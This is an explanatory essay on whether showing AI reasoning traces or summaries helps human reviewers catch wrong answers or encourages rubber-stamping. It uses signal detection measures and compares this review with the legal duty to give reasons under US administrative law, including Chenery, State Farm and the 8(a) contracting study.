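# Does Showing a Model's Reasoning Improve Human Review or Encourage Rubber-Stamping?

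## What does the reviewer see, and what would count as better review?

Many AI models now give written reasoning along with their answers. A person often has to accept, reject or correct such an answer before anyone acts on it, and the usual hope is that reading the reasoning will help this reviewer do the job better. There is an older version of this hope in law, where agencies and courts must often state the grounds for their decisions, partly so that others can check them. In both settings, giving reasons can affect whoever gives them as well as whoever reviews them, and evidence of one effect is not evidence of the other. For example, a judge who has to write an opinion may decide more carefully even if nobody reads it.

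Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, put people in the reviewer's position on a small scale. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each of them eight problems from the entrance examination for India's top engineering colleges. One problem was to find the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, with four options. Participants saw the AI's answer, option A (π²/4 − 2), which was correct, and some also saw about a page of the model's working. They then judged whether the answer was correct, yes or no, with a reminder that a wrong call would cost them 25 cents of their bonus. Overall, the AI was wrong on four of the eight problems. Most participants knew enough mathematics to follow the working but not to solve the problems themselves, which is roughly the position of many real reviewers.

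### From chain of thought to the reviewer's screen

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and each token depends on the text before it. If the model writes out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers, the answer can build on that text and tends to be better on hard problems. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, describes a typical chain of thought as containing a restatement of the question, attempts at an approach, checks of intermediate results, and paths that the model drops when they fail.

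The chain of thought exists to get answers right, and people began using it as an explanation only later. OpenAI says its models generate a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response, and a person would need an hour or more to read the longest chains.

The reviewer sees one of several texts, and the integral problem shows how much they differ. The answer came from DeepSeek R1, a model whose chain of thought anyone can read. A *reasoning trace* is that chain of thought shown to a reader in full. Early in this trace, the model applies a shortcut: for an even function f, the integral of f(x)/(1 + eˣ) from −a to a equals the integral of f(x) from 0 to a. A few lines later, the trace contains the question "Is that property always valid?" The model then derives the shortcut from scratch by substituting −x for x and adding the two versions of the integral. After some integration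 by parts, the trace returns to the condition that f be even.

A *reasoning summary* is a shorter text used in place of the trace. In this experiment, another model wrote it in under 250 words. In the summary of the integral problem, the shortcut appears as a plain statement, with no doubt or derivation, and the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations" replaces most of the integration by parts. A participant who wondered about the shortcut would find nothing in the summary to check.

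An *after-the-fact explanation* is a justification that a model writes once the answer is fixed. Here the researchers gave a different model the problem and R1's answer, and told it to explain why the answer was correct. That model wrote a tidy proof that derives the shortcut in a few lines and works through both integrations. Someone who knows calculus could probably check the proof faster than the trace. But the proof played no part in producing the answer, and the researchers would have given the same instruction if the answer had been wrong. Whether a reader can check a text is therefore separate from whether the text is *faithful*, meaning that it reports what actually determined the answer.

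A prompt that asks for the verdict first can also produce an after-the-fact explanation, even if nobody intended one. Court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies, a plaintiff, show that Justin Fox of the US Department of Government Efficiency submitted descriptions of 1,162 humanities grants to ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Each reply had to fit in 120 characters and begin with "Yes." or "No." before a brief explanation. Unless the model first reasoned out of sight, it generated the verdict before any reasoning. Techdirt's *Turns Out The DOGE Bros Who Killed Humanities Grants Are Kinda Sensitive*, a hostile account, repeats one explanation from The New York Times. The grant was to pay for work on the building of an Alaskan archive of Indigenous languages, and the reason given against it was that this risked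 "promoting inclusion and diverse perspectives." Fox called the exercise an "intermediary step". ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that a judge later ruled the grant terminations unlawful and found that the department had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics to carry them out. However much weight the chatbot's output had, a person reading the spreadsheet of replies saw a one-word verdict and a brief reason supporting it for each grant.

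### What the leading products show

In late 2026, the big American developers show either a summary of a model's reasoning or nothing. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and returns a summary only to developers who ask for one. Anthropic does not return the raw chain of thought under any setting. A different model writes the summary, which is off by default on Claude Fable 5.2 and the company's other recent models. The model may refuse if a user asks it to put its internal reasoning in the answer instead. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 series, also describes providing summaries on request and withholding the raw text.

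Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, and Anthropic switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic says it summarizes to prevent misuse. The main exception among well-known developers is the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its current models return the full chain of thought in a field beside the answer, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* has this on by default.

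These documents describe what a developer's software receives, and the developer then decides what to show a reviewer. For consumer products, *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT typically puts its reasoning in a drop-down that users may not open. So a reviewer who "has access to the reasoning" may have only a summary, and may have to click to see it. Experiments with full traces, which mostly need open models, therefore test something that users of the most popular systems do not see.

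Summaries vary widely in how much they help a reviewer. Anthropic's documentation has a sample that finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 by listing each division (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0), which gives the answer 21. Anyone can verify every line. OpenAI's sample, for a question about the capital of France, calls the answer a well-known fact and spends most of its length on tone, including whether to add "just a hint of that charm." Nothing in it would help a reviewer who was unsure about Paris. The difference comes partly from the questions, since recalling a fact involves hardly any of the steps that arithmetic does.

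### Two expectations about what reasons do

One expectation is that visible reasoning exposes errors. A wrong answer to a long problem often comes from a particular wrong step, which is easier to check than the whole problem. Google similarly advises developers to study the thought summary when a response is disappointing, to see how the model broke down the task and reached its conclusion. The reasoning can help a reviewer only if the mistake is visible in the text and the reviewer looks for it and knows enough to recognize it. When these conditions hold, the reviewer should accept fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones as before, or more.

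The competing expectation is that seeing a model's reasoning persuades reviewers to accept its answer. Fluent step-by-step reasoning resembles a competent person's work, and a reader who cannot check it may take that resemblance as evidence that the answer is correct. Palod and colleagues suspect that this happens with reasoning traces. Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier research in which even explanations with no informative content affected people's trust in a system. A reviewer susceptible to this influence will accept more answers, both right and wrong.

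Both could be true at once. The same trace might expose a mistake to someone who reads line by line but reassure someone who skims. Full traces also contain false starts and second thoughts, and a reviewer who takes "But wait" as a sign of trouble may start to reject right answers too. Telling these possibilities apart requires looking at reviews of right and wrong answers separately.

### Measuring discrimination and acceptance bias

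Let H be the share of right answers that the reviewer accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that the reviewer accepts. F measures *overreliance*, which means accepting a model's wrong answers. A perfect reviewer has H = 1 and F = 0.

Real reviewers are well short of that, and H and F tend to move together, because a reviewer who becomes more generous accepts more right and wrong answers alike. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, can separate generosity from skill. It assumes that each answer gives the reviewer some impression of how sound it is, and that these impressions vary but are better on average for right answers. The reviewer accepts every answer whose impression clears some cut-off. Showing the reasoning could push the impressions of right and wrong answers further apart, or it could lower the cut-off.

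The measure of the gap between impressions is *discrimination*:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure of where the cut-off lies is *acceptance bias*:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into the point on the bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and a d′ of 1 means that the reviewer's average impressions of right and wrong answers are one standard deviation apart. A negative c means that the reviewer leans towards yes, and a positive c means that the reviewer leans towards no.

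*Rubber-stamping* then means approving answers almost regardless of whether they are sound, which can be measured as a d′ close to 0 and a c well below 0. A reviewer who approves 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones has a d′ of 0 and a c of about −1.64. A low c alone doesn't show that review is poor, because if a model is nearly always right, a reviewer who can still pick out the worst answers may sensibly approve most of the others.

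Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The same reviewer judges them once without seeing the model's reasoning and once with it.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 12 | 17 |
| H | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 72 | 79 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.59 | 0.61 |
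| Acceptance bias, c | −0.55 | −1.34 |

With the reasoning shown, correct verdicts rise from 72 to 79, but d′ barely moves. The reviewer's cut-off has shifted, so they approve answers far more readily. This produces more correct verdicts because most of the answers are right, but it also produces five more wrong approvals.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a wrong rejection does 1 unit of harm and a wrong approval does k. Without reasoning, the reviewer wrongly rejects 16 answers and wrongly approves 12, so the total harm is 16 + 12k. With reasoning, it is 4 + 17k. The reasoning therefore reduces total harm only if a wrong approval is less than 2.4 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues lost 25 cents for either mistake, so k was 1. It is much larger for someone who approves bank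 transfers or drug doses.

With discrimination as weak as in this example, review can be worse than no review. Accepting all 100 answers unread gives a loss of 20k, which is the lowest of any policy when k is below about 1.3. Rejecting them all gives a loss of 80, which is the lowest when k is above about 5.3. Review with reasoning is best only when k is between 1.3 and 2.4, and review without reasoning only when k is between 2.4 and 5.3. These comparisons ignore the reviewer's time. Better discrimination would widen the range of k in which review is worth doing, while shifting the cut-off would mainly trade one kind of mistake for the other.

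### Why the simpler measures mislead

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of review for three reasons. First, a person can score well by accepting everything. In the example, that person would get 80 verdicts right, more than the reviewer does in either condition. Second, accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If half the answers were wrong and the reviewer's H and F in each condition stayed the same, showing the reasoning would lower accuracy from 60% to 55% instead of raising it. A researcher could therefore report a benefit or a harm from identical behavior, depending on the mix of problems. Third, accuracy can rank a real improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones below a greater willingness to accept answers. If the reasoning had left H at 0.80 and cut F from 0.60 to 0.40, d′ would have nearly doubled, to 1.09, but the reviewer would have given only 76 correct verdicts,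 compared with the 79 that came from accepting more often.

Agreement is the share of the model's answers that the reviewer accepts, and organizations can track it without knowing which answers were right. In the example it rises from 76% to 93%. That could happen because the reviewer recognizes more good answers or because the reviewer has stopped checking. Even an agreement rate that matches the model's accuracy is little evidence of careful review, since a reviewer could reach it by approving 80 answers at random. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the answer and people who saw arguments for and against it both accepted 57.3% of answers, but the second group judged more of them correctly.

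Palod and colleagues also report false trust, the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong. This is useful to anyone who relies on the approved answers. In the invented example, it rises from 16% to 18%. Like accuracy, however, it changes with the model's error rate, rising when the model makes more mistakes even if the reviewer behaves exactly as before. On the half-wrong set, the same H and F would give 43% and 47%.

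Unlike these measures, self-reported trust reflects how people feel about a system, not whether they caught its mistakes. Fernandes and colleagues found that reasoning summaries raised trust but did not change performance. Preference can also differ from performance. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), people preferred reasoning laid out as plans and subproblems, but plainer step-by-step text was better for finding errors. More trust would be good if people placed it in correct answers, but a questionnaire about the system as a whole cannot show whether they did.

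Discrimination has limits too. A rejected wrong answer counts as a success in d′ even if the reviewer rejected it for a bad reason. This matters when the reviewer must also correct the answer, which requires finding the faulty step. Lim and colleagues tested this ability by planting a single error in otherwise correct working and asking people to point to it. The d′ formula also assumes that reviewers' impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell-shaped distributions with equal spread. The simple difference H − F rests on other assumptions, and in the invented example it falls by half, from 0.20 to 0.10, while d′ is unchanged.

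Small samples are probably the bigger worry in practice. If the reviewer in the example had accepted 16 of the 20 wrong answers with the reasoning on screen, d′ would have been 0.80 and the reasoning would have looked helpful. With 18, d′ would have been 0.36 and the reasoning would have looked harmful. Accepting one more or one fewer wrong answer would therefore change the conclusion. The study by Palod and colleagues had groups of 25 people, and each participant saw only four wrong answers.

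## Why must agencies and courts give reasons, and how are those reasons checked?

People who judged DeepSeek's answer to the integral had to say whether it was right. A US federal court reviewing an agency's decision has a narrower job. Judges ask whether the agency had the legal power to act and whether the reasons it gave are sound, and they may uphold a decision they would not have made themselves.

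Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, an agency that wants to make a rule must usually publish a proposal, invite public comments, and issue the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. These statements can fill hundreds of pages, partly because agencies write them with a lawsuit in mind. Agencies also decide individual cases, such as whether one company may reorganize, and explain those decisions in written orders.

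Someone harmed by the decision can then sue. The court reviews the decision using the *record*, which is the evidence and arguments the agency had when it decided, including public comments, studies and its own earlier findings. Under the APA, the court must "hold unlawful and set aside" action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Courts have long treated a badly explained decision as arbitrary, although those words do not mention explanations. If the explanation is inadequate, the court normally sends the matter back to the agency (a remand) and often annuls the decision too. *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving* (Kochan, 2026) cites a count by Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott in which an inadequate rationale accounted for 20.7% of remands in 1985.

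### A court may use only the agency's own grounds

The central rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), a dispute over shares in a utility holding company. The company needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reorganize. While the SEC was considering a series of plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 preferred shares on the open market for about $328,000. The fourth plan would have converted those shares into stock in the new company with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC found no fraud, but it approved the plan only after it was amended to make the managers give up these shares at cost plus 4% interest, while other preferred shareholders received new stock.

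The SEC justified its order by saying judges had already established that managers owe shareholders a duty of fair dealing and so may not trade in the company's stock during a reorganization. Justice Frankfurter, writing for the majority, reviewed the cases the SEC had relied on and found that they established no such ban. The SEC's lawyers then offered a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganization and the SEC knew from long experience how they could exploit that control. Frankfurter accepted that the SEC might have had the power to impose a ban for these reasons. But the SEC had not given them when it acted, so the order could not stand.

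This rule is stricter than the one appeals courts apply to lower courts. If a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong reason, the appeals court affirms, because sending the case back would waste time. Frankfurter wrote that "a judicial judgment cannot be made to do service for an administrative judgment." He explained that Congress had given this policy choice to the SEC, so judges who supplied the missing policy reason would be making a choice that the SEC had never made.

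Justice Black, dissenting, thought the SEC's grounds were already clear and that the remand would only get the Court "more words". He had a point, since the SEC took no new evidence on remand, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, and in 1945 it again refused to give the managers equal treatment. This time it relied on the 1935 Act and its own experience. It reasoned that managers could influence the share price, controlled the plan, and might learn the SEC's attitude early, so buying stock gave them a motive to steer the process for their own gain. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new order in an opinion by Justice Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent four years earlier. He restated the rule and added that an agency must be clear, since a court should not have to "guess at the theory underlying the agency's action."

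In a passage reproduced in The Laboratorium's *I Give Up* (2003), Justice Jackson mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's "accumulated experience in solving a problem with which it had never before been confronted."

The 1943 remand led to a decision that rested on the SEC's own policy judgment, stated openly enough for a court to test it. The managers still lost. Judged by outcomes alone, the 1943 ruling therefore looks like a wrong rejection, because the Court threw out a result that it later accepted.

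### What counts as a good enough reason

*Chenery* established which reasons a court may look at. Forty years later, Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, set out the usual test of whether they are adequate. The agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made." Its rule is normally arbitrary if the agency did any of the following:

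- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it
- reached a conclusion so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise could account for it

The case concerned a car safety requirement that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) cancelled in 1981, before it took effect. In 1977 the government had ordered carmakers to phase in "passive restraints", which protect people who don't buckle up. Carmakers could choose between airbags and seatbelts that fasten automatically. NHTSA had expected 60% of new cars to have airbags, but by 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them. Most of these belts would be easy to detach, and people might detach them permanently. NHTSA said it could not reliably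 predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, so the cost of about $1 billion was hard to justify.

The conclusion does not follow, even though each step sounds sensible. If detachable belts don't work, NHTSA had a reason to stop accepting them, but not to give up on airbags, which it still considered effective. White found that the agency's statement contained "not one sentence" about requiring airbags alone, so it had failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. All nine justices agreed on this. In court, the carmakers' side offered reasons against an airbag requirement, including difficulties with small cars and a hostile public reaction. White refused to consider them because they were not NHTSA's reasons.

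The justices split five to four over the detachable belts, though all nine applied the same test to the same text. In surveys, drivers whose cars had automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. NHTSA discounted these results because the cars also had a device that prevented starting with the belt unfastened, and because their buyers were not typical. White accepted this as a matter for the agency's expertise. But he faulted NHTSA for ignoring inertia. An automatic belt, once attached, keeps working until someone detaches it, so people who wear a belt only sometimes might end up wearing it nearly always. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four who disagreed, said the explanation, "while by no means a model, is adequate."

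Another belt could not be detached but would spool out to let the occupant escape. NHTSA had grouped it with other devices that force people to buckle up, and worried that the public would fear being trapped. Yet in 1978 it had approved this same design and found that escape would not be a serious problem. White said that NHTSA was free to change its mind but had to explain why.

The remand ended differently from the one in *Chenery*. According to a later Justice Department filing, the government went on to require passive restraints, phased in from September 1986. But carmakers could still comply by installing detachable belts. The Court had required NHTSA to consider an airbags-only rule but left the government free to reject one.

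### Reasons that come too late

A *post hoc rationalization* is a justification offered after a decision in place of the grounds given at the time. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court refused to accept such justifications from an agency's lawyers. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), it applied the same ban to the head of the agency.

The case concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). Under the program, about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children were protected from deportation and eligible for work permits. In September 2017 the Attorney General advised the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Elaine Duke, that DACA was unlawful. Duke ended the program the next day for that reason. Several groups sued, and one district court found her explanation inadequate but gave the department 90 days to issue a fuller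 one. In a second memorandum, Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left the decision in place, repeated that the program was illegal, and added several new reasons for ending it.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a majority of five, held that Nielsen could either explain more fully what the department had been thinking in 2017 or make a new decision and give new reasons for it. She had chosen not to make a new decision, so her new reasons did not count. The majority's concern was partly that people should be able to trust that an agency's reasons are more than convenient positions for a lawsuit, and by then three courts had identified flaws in the first explanation. Justice Kavanaugh disagreed, arguing that the ban covered lawyers' arguments in litigation, not an official explanation by the Secretary.

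That left Duke's memorandum, which had a gap much like NHTSA's. DACA deferred deportation and made recipients eligible for benefits such as work permits. The legal objection Duke relied on concerned the benefits. She could have ended those and kept the protection from deportation, but she did not discuss this option. She also did not consider how much people had come to rely on the program.

The ban depends on when an agency gives its reasons, so it does not guarantee that they are sincere. An official could decide for one reason and write down another the same afternoon, and courts are reluctant to question officials about what they were thinking.

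### What the court has besides the explanation

Someone who read only NHTSA's statement could easily have missed the problem with airbags, because the problem was an omission. The justices knew to look for it because insurers had sued, and the insurers' lawyers had a strong incentive to find it. The carmakers' lawyers had the opposite incentive. A judge in this position only has to decide between the two sides' arguments, without having to think up the best objection or the best reply.

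White could also compare NHTSA's explanation with the record, which contained the finding that airbags were effective, the surveys of belt use and the 1978 approval of the spooling belt. NHTSA had not written these documents to defend this decision. By contrast, a participant who sees a page of the model's working can check whether the steps follow from one another, but has little to compare them with unless they already know the mathematics.

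Before an agency's decision is final, engineers, companies or local residents can point out problems in public comments, which become part of the record. The agency can respond, and a court can later compare the objections with the responses. Many people with relevant knowledge have therefore examined the proposal before any judge sees it.

Finally, a court can annul the decision, and the agency then has to abandon it or do the work again. A person reviewing a model's answer can also reject it and ask for better reasons. But if the model only generates a defense of its existing answer, that defense is an after-the-fact explanation, like the one the Court refused to accept from Nielsen. Asking the model to solve the problem again from the start would be closer to making a new decision, which Nielsen chose not to do.

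Court review of an agency's reasons is slow and expensive. The SEC issued its first *Chenery* order in 1941, and the litigation ended in 1947. Courts can give cases this much attention because they see only the decisions that somebody thinks are worth suing over. A person who approves hundreds of a model's answers a week has nobody to pick out the doubtful ones.

### What the reasons are for

Legal scholars explain the duty to give reasons in different ways and disagree about who benefits. Martin Shapiro's account is the most practical, because it focuses on giving reviewers something to examine. In a passage that Kochan quotes, Shapiro argued that without a record of its deliberation an agency is "impervious to judicial review." He also expected officials who must give reasons to make more reasonable decisions.

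Frederick Schauer's "Giving Reasons" (1995) argues that giving a reason commits the decision-maker beyond the case at hand, because a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. If the SEC denies these managers a profit because buying stock during a reorganization creates a conflict of interest, its reason covers other managers who do the same. Stack, in *Putting Agency Reason-Giving to the Test*, describes this as a prima facie commitment, meaning that the decision-maker can depart from it later but needs grounds for doing so. Black made a similar point in *Chenery* when he called the ruling in a single case "a general advertisement to the trade". Because reasons create this commitment, an official who is sure about the current case but unsure about later ones may prefer to say as little as possible.

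Jerry Mashaw, who wrote about "reasoned administration", argued that agencies owe reasons to the people their decisions affect. He argued that someone subject to power without explanation is "a mere object of the law or political power" rather than a citizen capable of reasoning. If this is right, an agency should explain itself even when nobody will review the explanation and the decision would have been the same without it. Mashaw also thought reasons were essential to democratic government.

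Jed Stiglitz's *The Reasoning State*, as Stack summarizes it, starts from distrust of Congress. Voters can judge a broad aim, such as safer cars, but they can't tell whether detailed rules serve the public or an interest group. Congress therefore sets the aim and leaves the details to an agency that must work in the open and justify its choices. People then have more reason to trust the result, so the duty to explain is part of why Congress delegates. Stack finds the theory compelling but notes that Stiglitz's experiments did not test whether giving a reason constrains later decisions, the mechanism Schauer described.

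This kind of credibility is useful when someone has checked the reasons or could easily check them. Otherwise, an agency's reasons might persuade people regardless of their quality, which is also the worry about reasoning traces.

### Decisions without reasons

Kochan points out that required reason-giving is the exception in American government. Congress does not have to explain its statutes, and the President mostly does not have to explain his decisions. Stack (2007) observes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. Even judges write opinions largely by custom, although they have some specific duties to explain themselves. Federal judges, for example, must state their findings when they try a civil case without a jury.

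An appeals court can also issue a summary affirmance, which upholds a judgment in a single line without giving reasons. The court then does not make the commitment that Schauer says comes with giving reasons. When the Supreme Court affirms without an opinion, lower courts must respect the result, but they cannot assume that the justices agreed with the lower court's reasoning.

An American criminal jury usually announces only "guilty" or "not guilty". *Reasoned Verdicts* (Burd and Hans, 2018) describes how some European countries require more. Spanish jurors answer a list of questions about the facts and write a short explanation of the evidence that persuaded them, and a judge checks whether the explanation is sufficient. In one case, the jurors explained an acquittal with the single word "witnesses". In *Taxquet v. Belgium*, the European Court of Human Rights held that an unexplained murder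 conviction had violated the defendant's right to a fair trial. Its Grand Chamber agreed in 2010, but added that a jury need not give reasons if other protections are in place.

A legal system can make up for missing reasons with other safeguards. A jury, for example, has several members, hears both sides in open court and takes instructions from a judge. Supporters of unexplained verdicts also value the jury's independence, which might be weakened if a judge could reject its reasons.

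### How strict the Supreme Court has been since 2024

In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court applied these rules strictly. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had designed a plan for a large group of states to limit air pollution that drifts across state lines, but court rulings then removed many of those states. The remaining states argued that the EPA had never explained why the same limits still made sense for a smaller group. The Court voted five to four to put the plan on hold. An agency's action must be "reasonable and reasonably explained", a standard quoted by the law firm Haynes Boone.

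The disagreement was largely over what commenters had told the EPA. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Gorsuch's majority thought that the EPA had not adequately answered comments on the subject. Justice Barrett, in a dissent summarized by Cooley (2024), read the same comments as a complaint that the EPA had proposed its own plan before it finished rejecting the states' plans. She thought the EPA had answered that complaint. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review* notes that the APA does not explicitly require agencies to respond to comments. Lower courts developed that duty, and the majority seemed to take it for granted. The Court found only that the challengers would probably win and made no final judgment on the plan.

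The Court was more lenient in 2025. In April it unanimously overturned a ruling that the Food and Drug Administration had acted arbitrarily when it refused to allow sales of certain flavored vaping liquids, as Reason's *The Supreme Court Blesses the FDA's Rejection of Flavored Nicotine Vapes* reports. In May it decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about a planned 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the environmental review for not sufficiently covering the additional drilling and refining that the railway might bring. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent and told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of such reviews. That leaves agencies more room to decide which aspects of a problem are important, at least in environmental reviews.

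In 2026, courts increasingly had to decide whether they could review an agency's reasons at all. On June 25, the Supreme Court ruled on the government's decision to end Temporary Protected Status for Syrians and Haitians. This status lets people from countries in crisis stay in the United States. According to Dorsey & Whitney (2026), the Court held that the statute bars courts from reviewing nonconstitutional challenges, including claims under the APA. In *Regents*, by contrast, the Court decided that it could review the end of DACA before it considered the quality of Duke's reasons. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Emphasizes That Threshold Questions Can Reshape Regulatory Litigation* (2026) treats the June ruling as one of several in which such preliminary questions can settle a case before a court considers whether the agency was arbitrary.

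Scholars disagree about how closely courts should review agencies' reasons. In The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026), Richard Pierce urges the Court to keep the strong duty to give reasons from *State Farm*. Bolinder (2026) argues that judges who reach the question of whether an agency acted arbitrarily must defer heavily to the agency. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that the administration has also asked the Court to decide whether the APA lets federal judges annul a rule for everyone. If the APA does not, an agency whose reasons fail in court might still be able to apply the rule to people who did not sue.

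## Does having to give reasons change what officials and judges decide?

How strictly courts should review agencies' reasons depends partly on whether having to give them changes any decisions. For about a century, legal realists have doubted that it does. In their view, officials and judges decide on political or emotional grounds and then write whatever will justify the result. The second *Chenery* order, in which the SEC reached the same outcome on better grounds, is consistent with this view.

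The effect of having to give reasons is hard to test because officials and judges explain almost every important decision they make. The decisions that come without reasons, such as a trial judge's rulings on evidence, tend to be minor, so they make a poor comparison. A researcher needs a set of similar decisions in which only some require an explanation.

### No-bid contracts above and below $20 million

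Federal purchasing provides such a set. Agencies normally have to let firms compete for a contract, and a 1984 law requires an agency that wants to skip the competition to publish a justification. Contracts under the 8(a) program, which supports small businesses with socially and economically disadvantaged owners, were exempt from this requirement. Congress later ended the exemption for 8(a) contracts worth more than $20 million, apparently because of concerns about the program's growth and possible corruption.

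Starting March 16, 2011, an official who wanted to award one of these large contracts without bids had to explain in writing why this was in the agency's best interest and why the price was fair. Another official had to approve the explanation, and the agency had to publish it. Officials could still make no-bid awards below $20 million without explaining them. The rules on when a no-bid award was legal did not change for contracts of any size.

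Jed Stiglitz, the author of *The Reasoning State*, studied what happened next. Stiglitz (2021), in *Empty Reasons?*, a draft, examined new 8(a) contracts from January 2007 to September 2015 that were worth more than $4 million, or $6.5 million in manufacturing. A simple before-and-after comparison of large contracts could mislead, since competition might have been growing anyway. He therefore subtracted the change among smaller contracts, a method called difference-in-differences:

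effect = (L₂ − L₁) − (S₂ − S₁)

L and S are the shares of large and small contracts that agencies opened to competition, and 1 and 2 mark the periods before and after the new rule. The method assumes that the two shares would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

In the simplest version of this calculation, competition increased by 25 percentage points. Adjusting for the year and the agency raises the estimate to 35 points, with a margin of error of about 20 points. Also adjusting for characteristics of the firms and the place of work lowers it to 31. Stiglitz also checked whether large and small contracts had begun to diverge a year early, which would have undermined the method. The estimates for that year were between 0 and 7 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

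The draft's second, larger estimate of about 50 points comes from comparing contracts just above $20 million with contracts just below. It is probably too high, because an official with a no-bid award that is hard to justify can price it at $19.9 million, which adds a no-bid award just below the line and removes one just above it. Stiglitz's formal tests in the draft did not find a sorting problem after the reform, but the version published in the Journal of Legal Studies, *Empty Reasons?* (Stiglitz 2025), reports that sophisticated entities did sort themselves around the threshold. The published paper's main conclusion is still that the requirement substantially increased competition. It bases this on difference-in-differences, a method that sorting affects much less. When Stiglitz dropped every contract within $1 million of the threshold in the draft, the 35-point estimate fell only to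 34.

He takes the sorting as further evidence that the requirement mattered, since nobody would bother to avoid a formality. That seems right, although it also means that some awards were made without meeting the requirement.

### Better thinking or less paperwork?

An official could avoid writing a justification by opening the contract to bids. Stiglitz calls this a "comply-or-explain" requirement. In *State Farm*, by contrast, NHTSA had to explain its rule whatever it decided. Some officials may have started on a justification, found that the case for a no-bid award was weak, and changed their minds. Others may have chosen competition because it meant less writing. The 35 points include both groups equally. Congress wanted more competition and may not have cared why officials chose it, but only the first group shows that giving reasons improves a decision.

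Compliance was poor at first. Agencies had made 14 no-bid awards under the new rule by the end of March 2012. *Federal Contracting* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the required justification for only three. In the other cases, officials had not heard of the requirement or were confused about what it involved. Even so, the number of large no-bid awards had dropped sharply in 2011. Some officials who knew about the rule may have stopped making such awards, but the drop may also have had other causes.

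Department of Defense officials suggested two explanations, according to GAO's *DOD Small Business Contracting* (2016). They overwhelmingly credited a department-wide push for competition, which they expected to bring better prices. Officials in almost half of the offices also mentioned smaller budgets or needs, which left most of their contracts below $20 million. Stiglitz's method removes the effect of this push if it affected large and small contracts equally. But if managers concentrated on the largest contracts, where they could save the most money, their efforts explain part of the 35 points.

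The department's threshold later rose, which allows a rough test in the opposite direction. From March 17, 2020, its officials needed a justification only for awards above $100 million. GAO's *DOD Small Business Contracting* (2022) counted 159 no-bid 8(a) awards above $22 million between October 2015 and September 2021. The department made 54 of these in the four and a half years before the change, or about 12 a year, and 105 in the year and a half after it, or about 68 a year. None of the 105 needed a justification. The increase is consistent with the old requirement having held officials back, but the annual number had been rising steadily since 2016, when it was six, and the old requirement still applied for most of that time. GAO did not attribute the increase to the new threshold.

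### Fewer large awards and different winners

The requirement also seems to have had drawbacks. In the draft, the number of large 8(a) awards fell by about 54% relative to the number of smaller ones. Stiglitz could not tell whether the missing awards were favors that nobody could have defended in public or worthwhile purchases that officials gave up because of the extra work. The study covers only the 8(a) program, so some of the missing awards may be purchases that agencies made through other programs.

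The winners changed too. Among large contracts, the share going to firms owned by Native American tribes, Alaska Native corporations or Native Hawaiians fell by about 35 percentage points relative to small contracts. The share going to firms with addresses in or around Washington, DC, rose by 21 points, although the work was not significantly more likely to take place there. Stiglitz suggests that Washington firms have easier access to lawyers who know how to handle such procedures. The evidence for the Washington increase is weaker, because it is only 1 point before he adjusts for year and agency.

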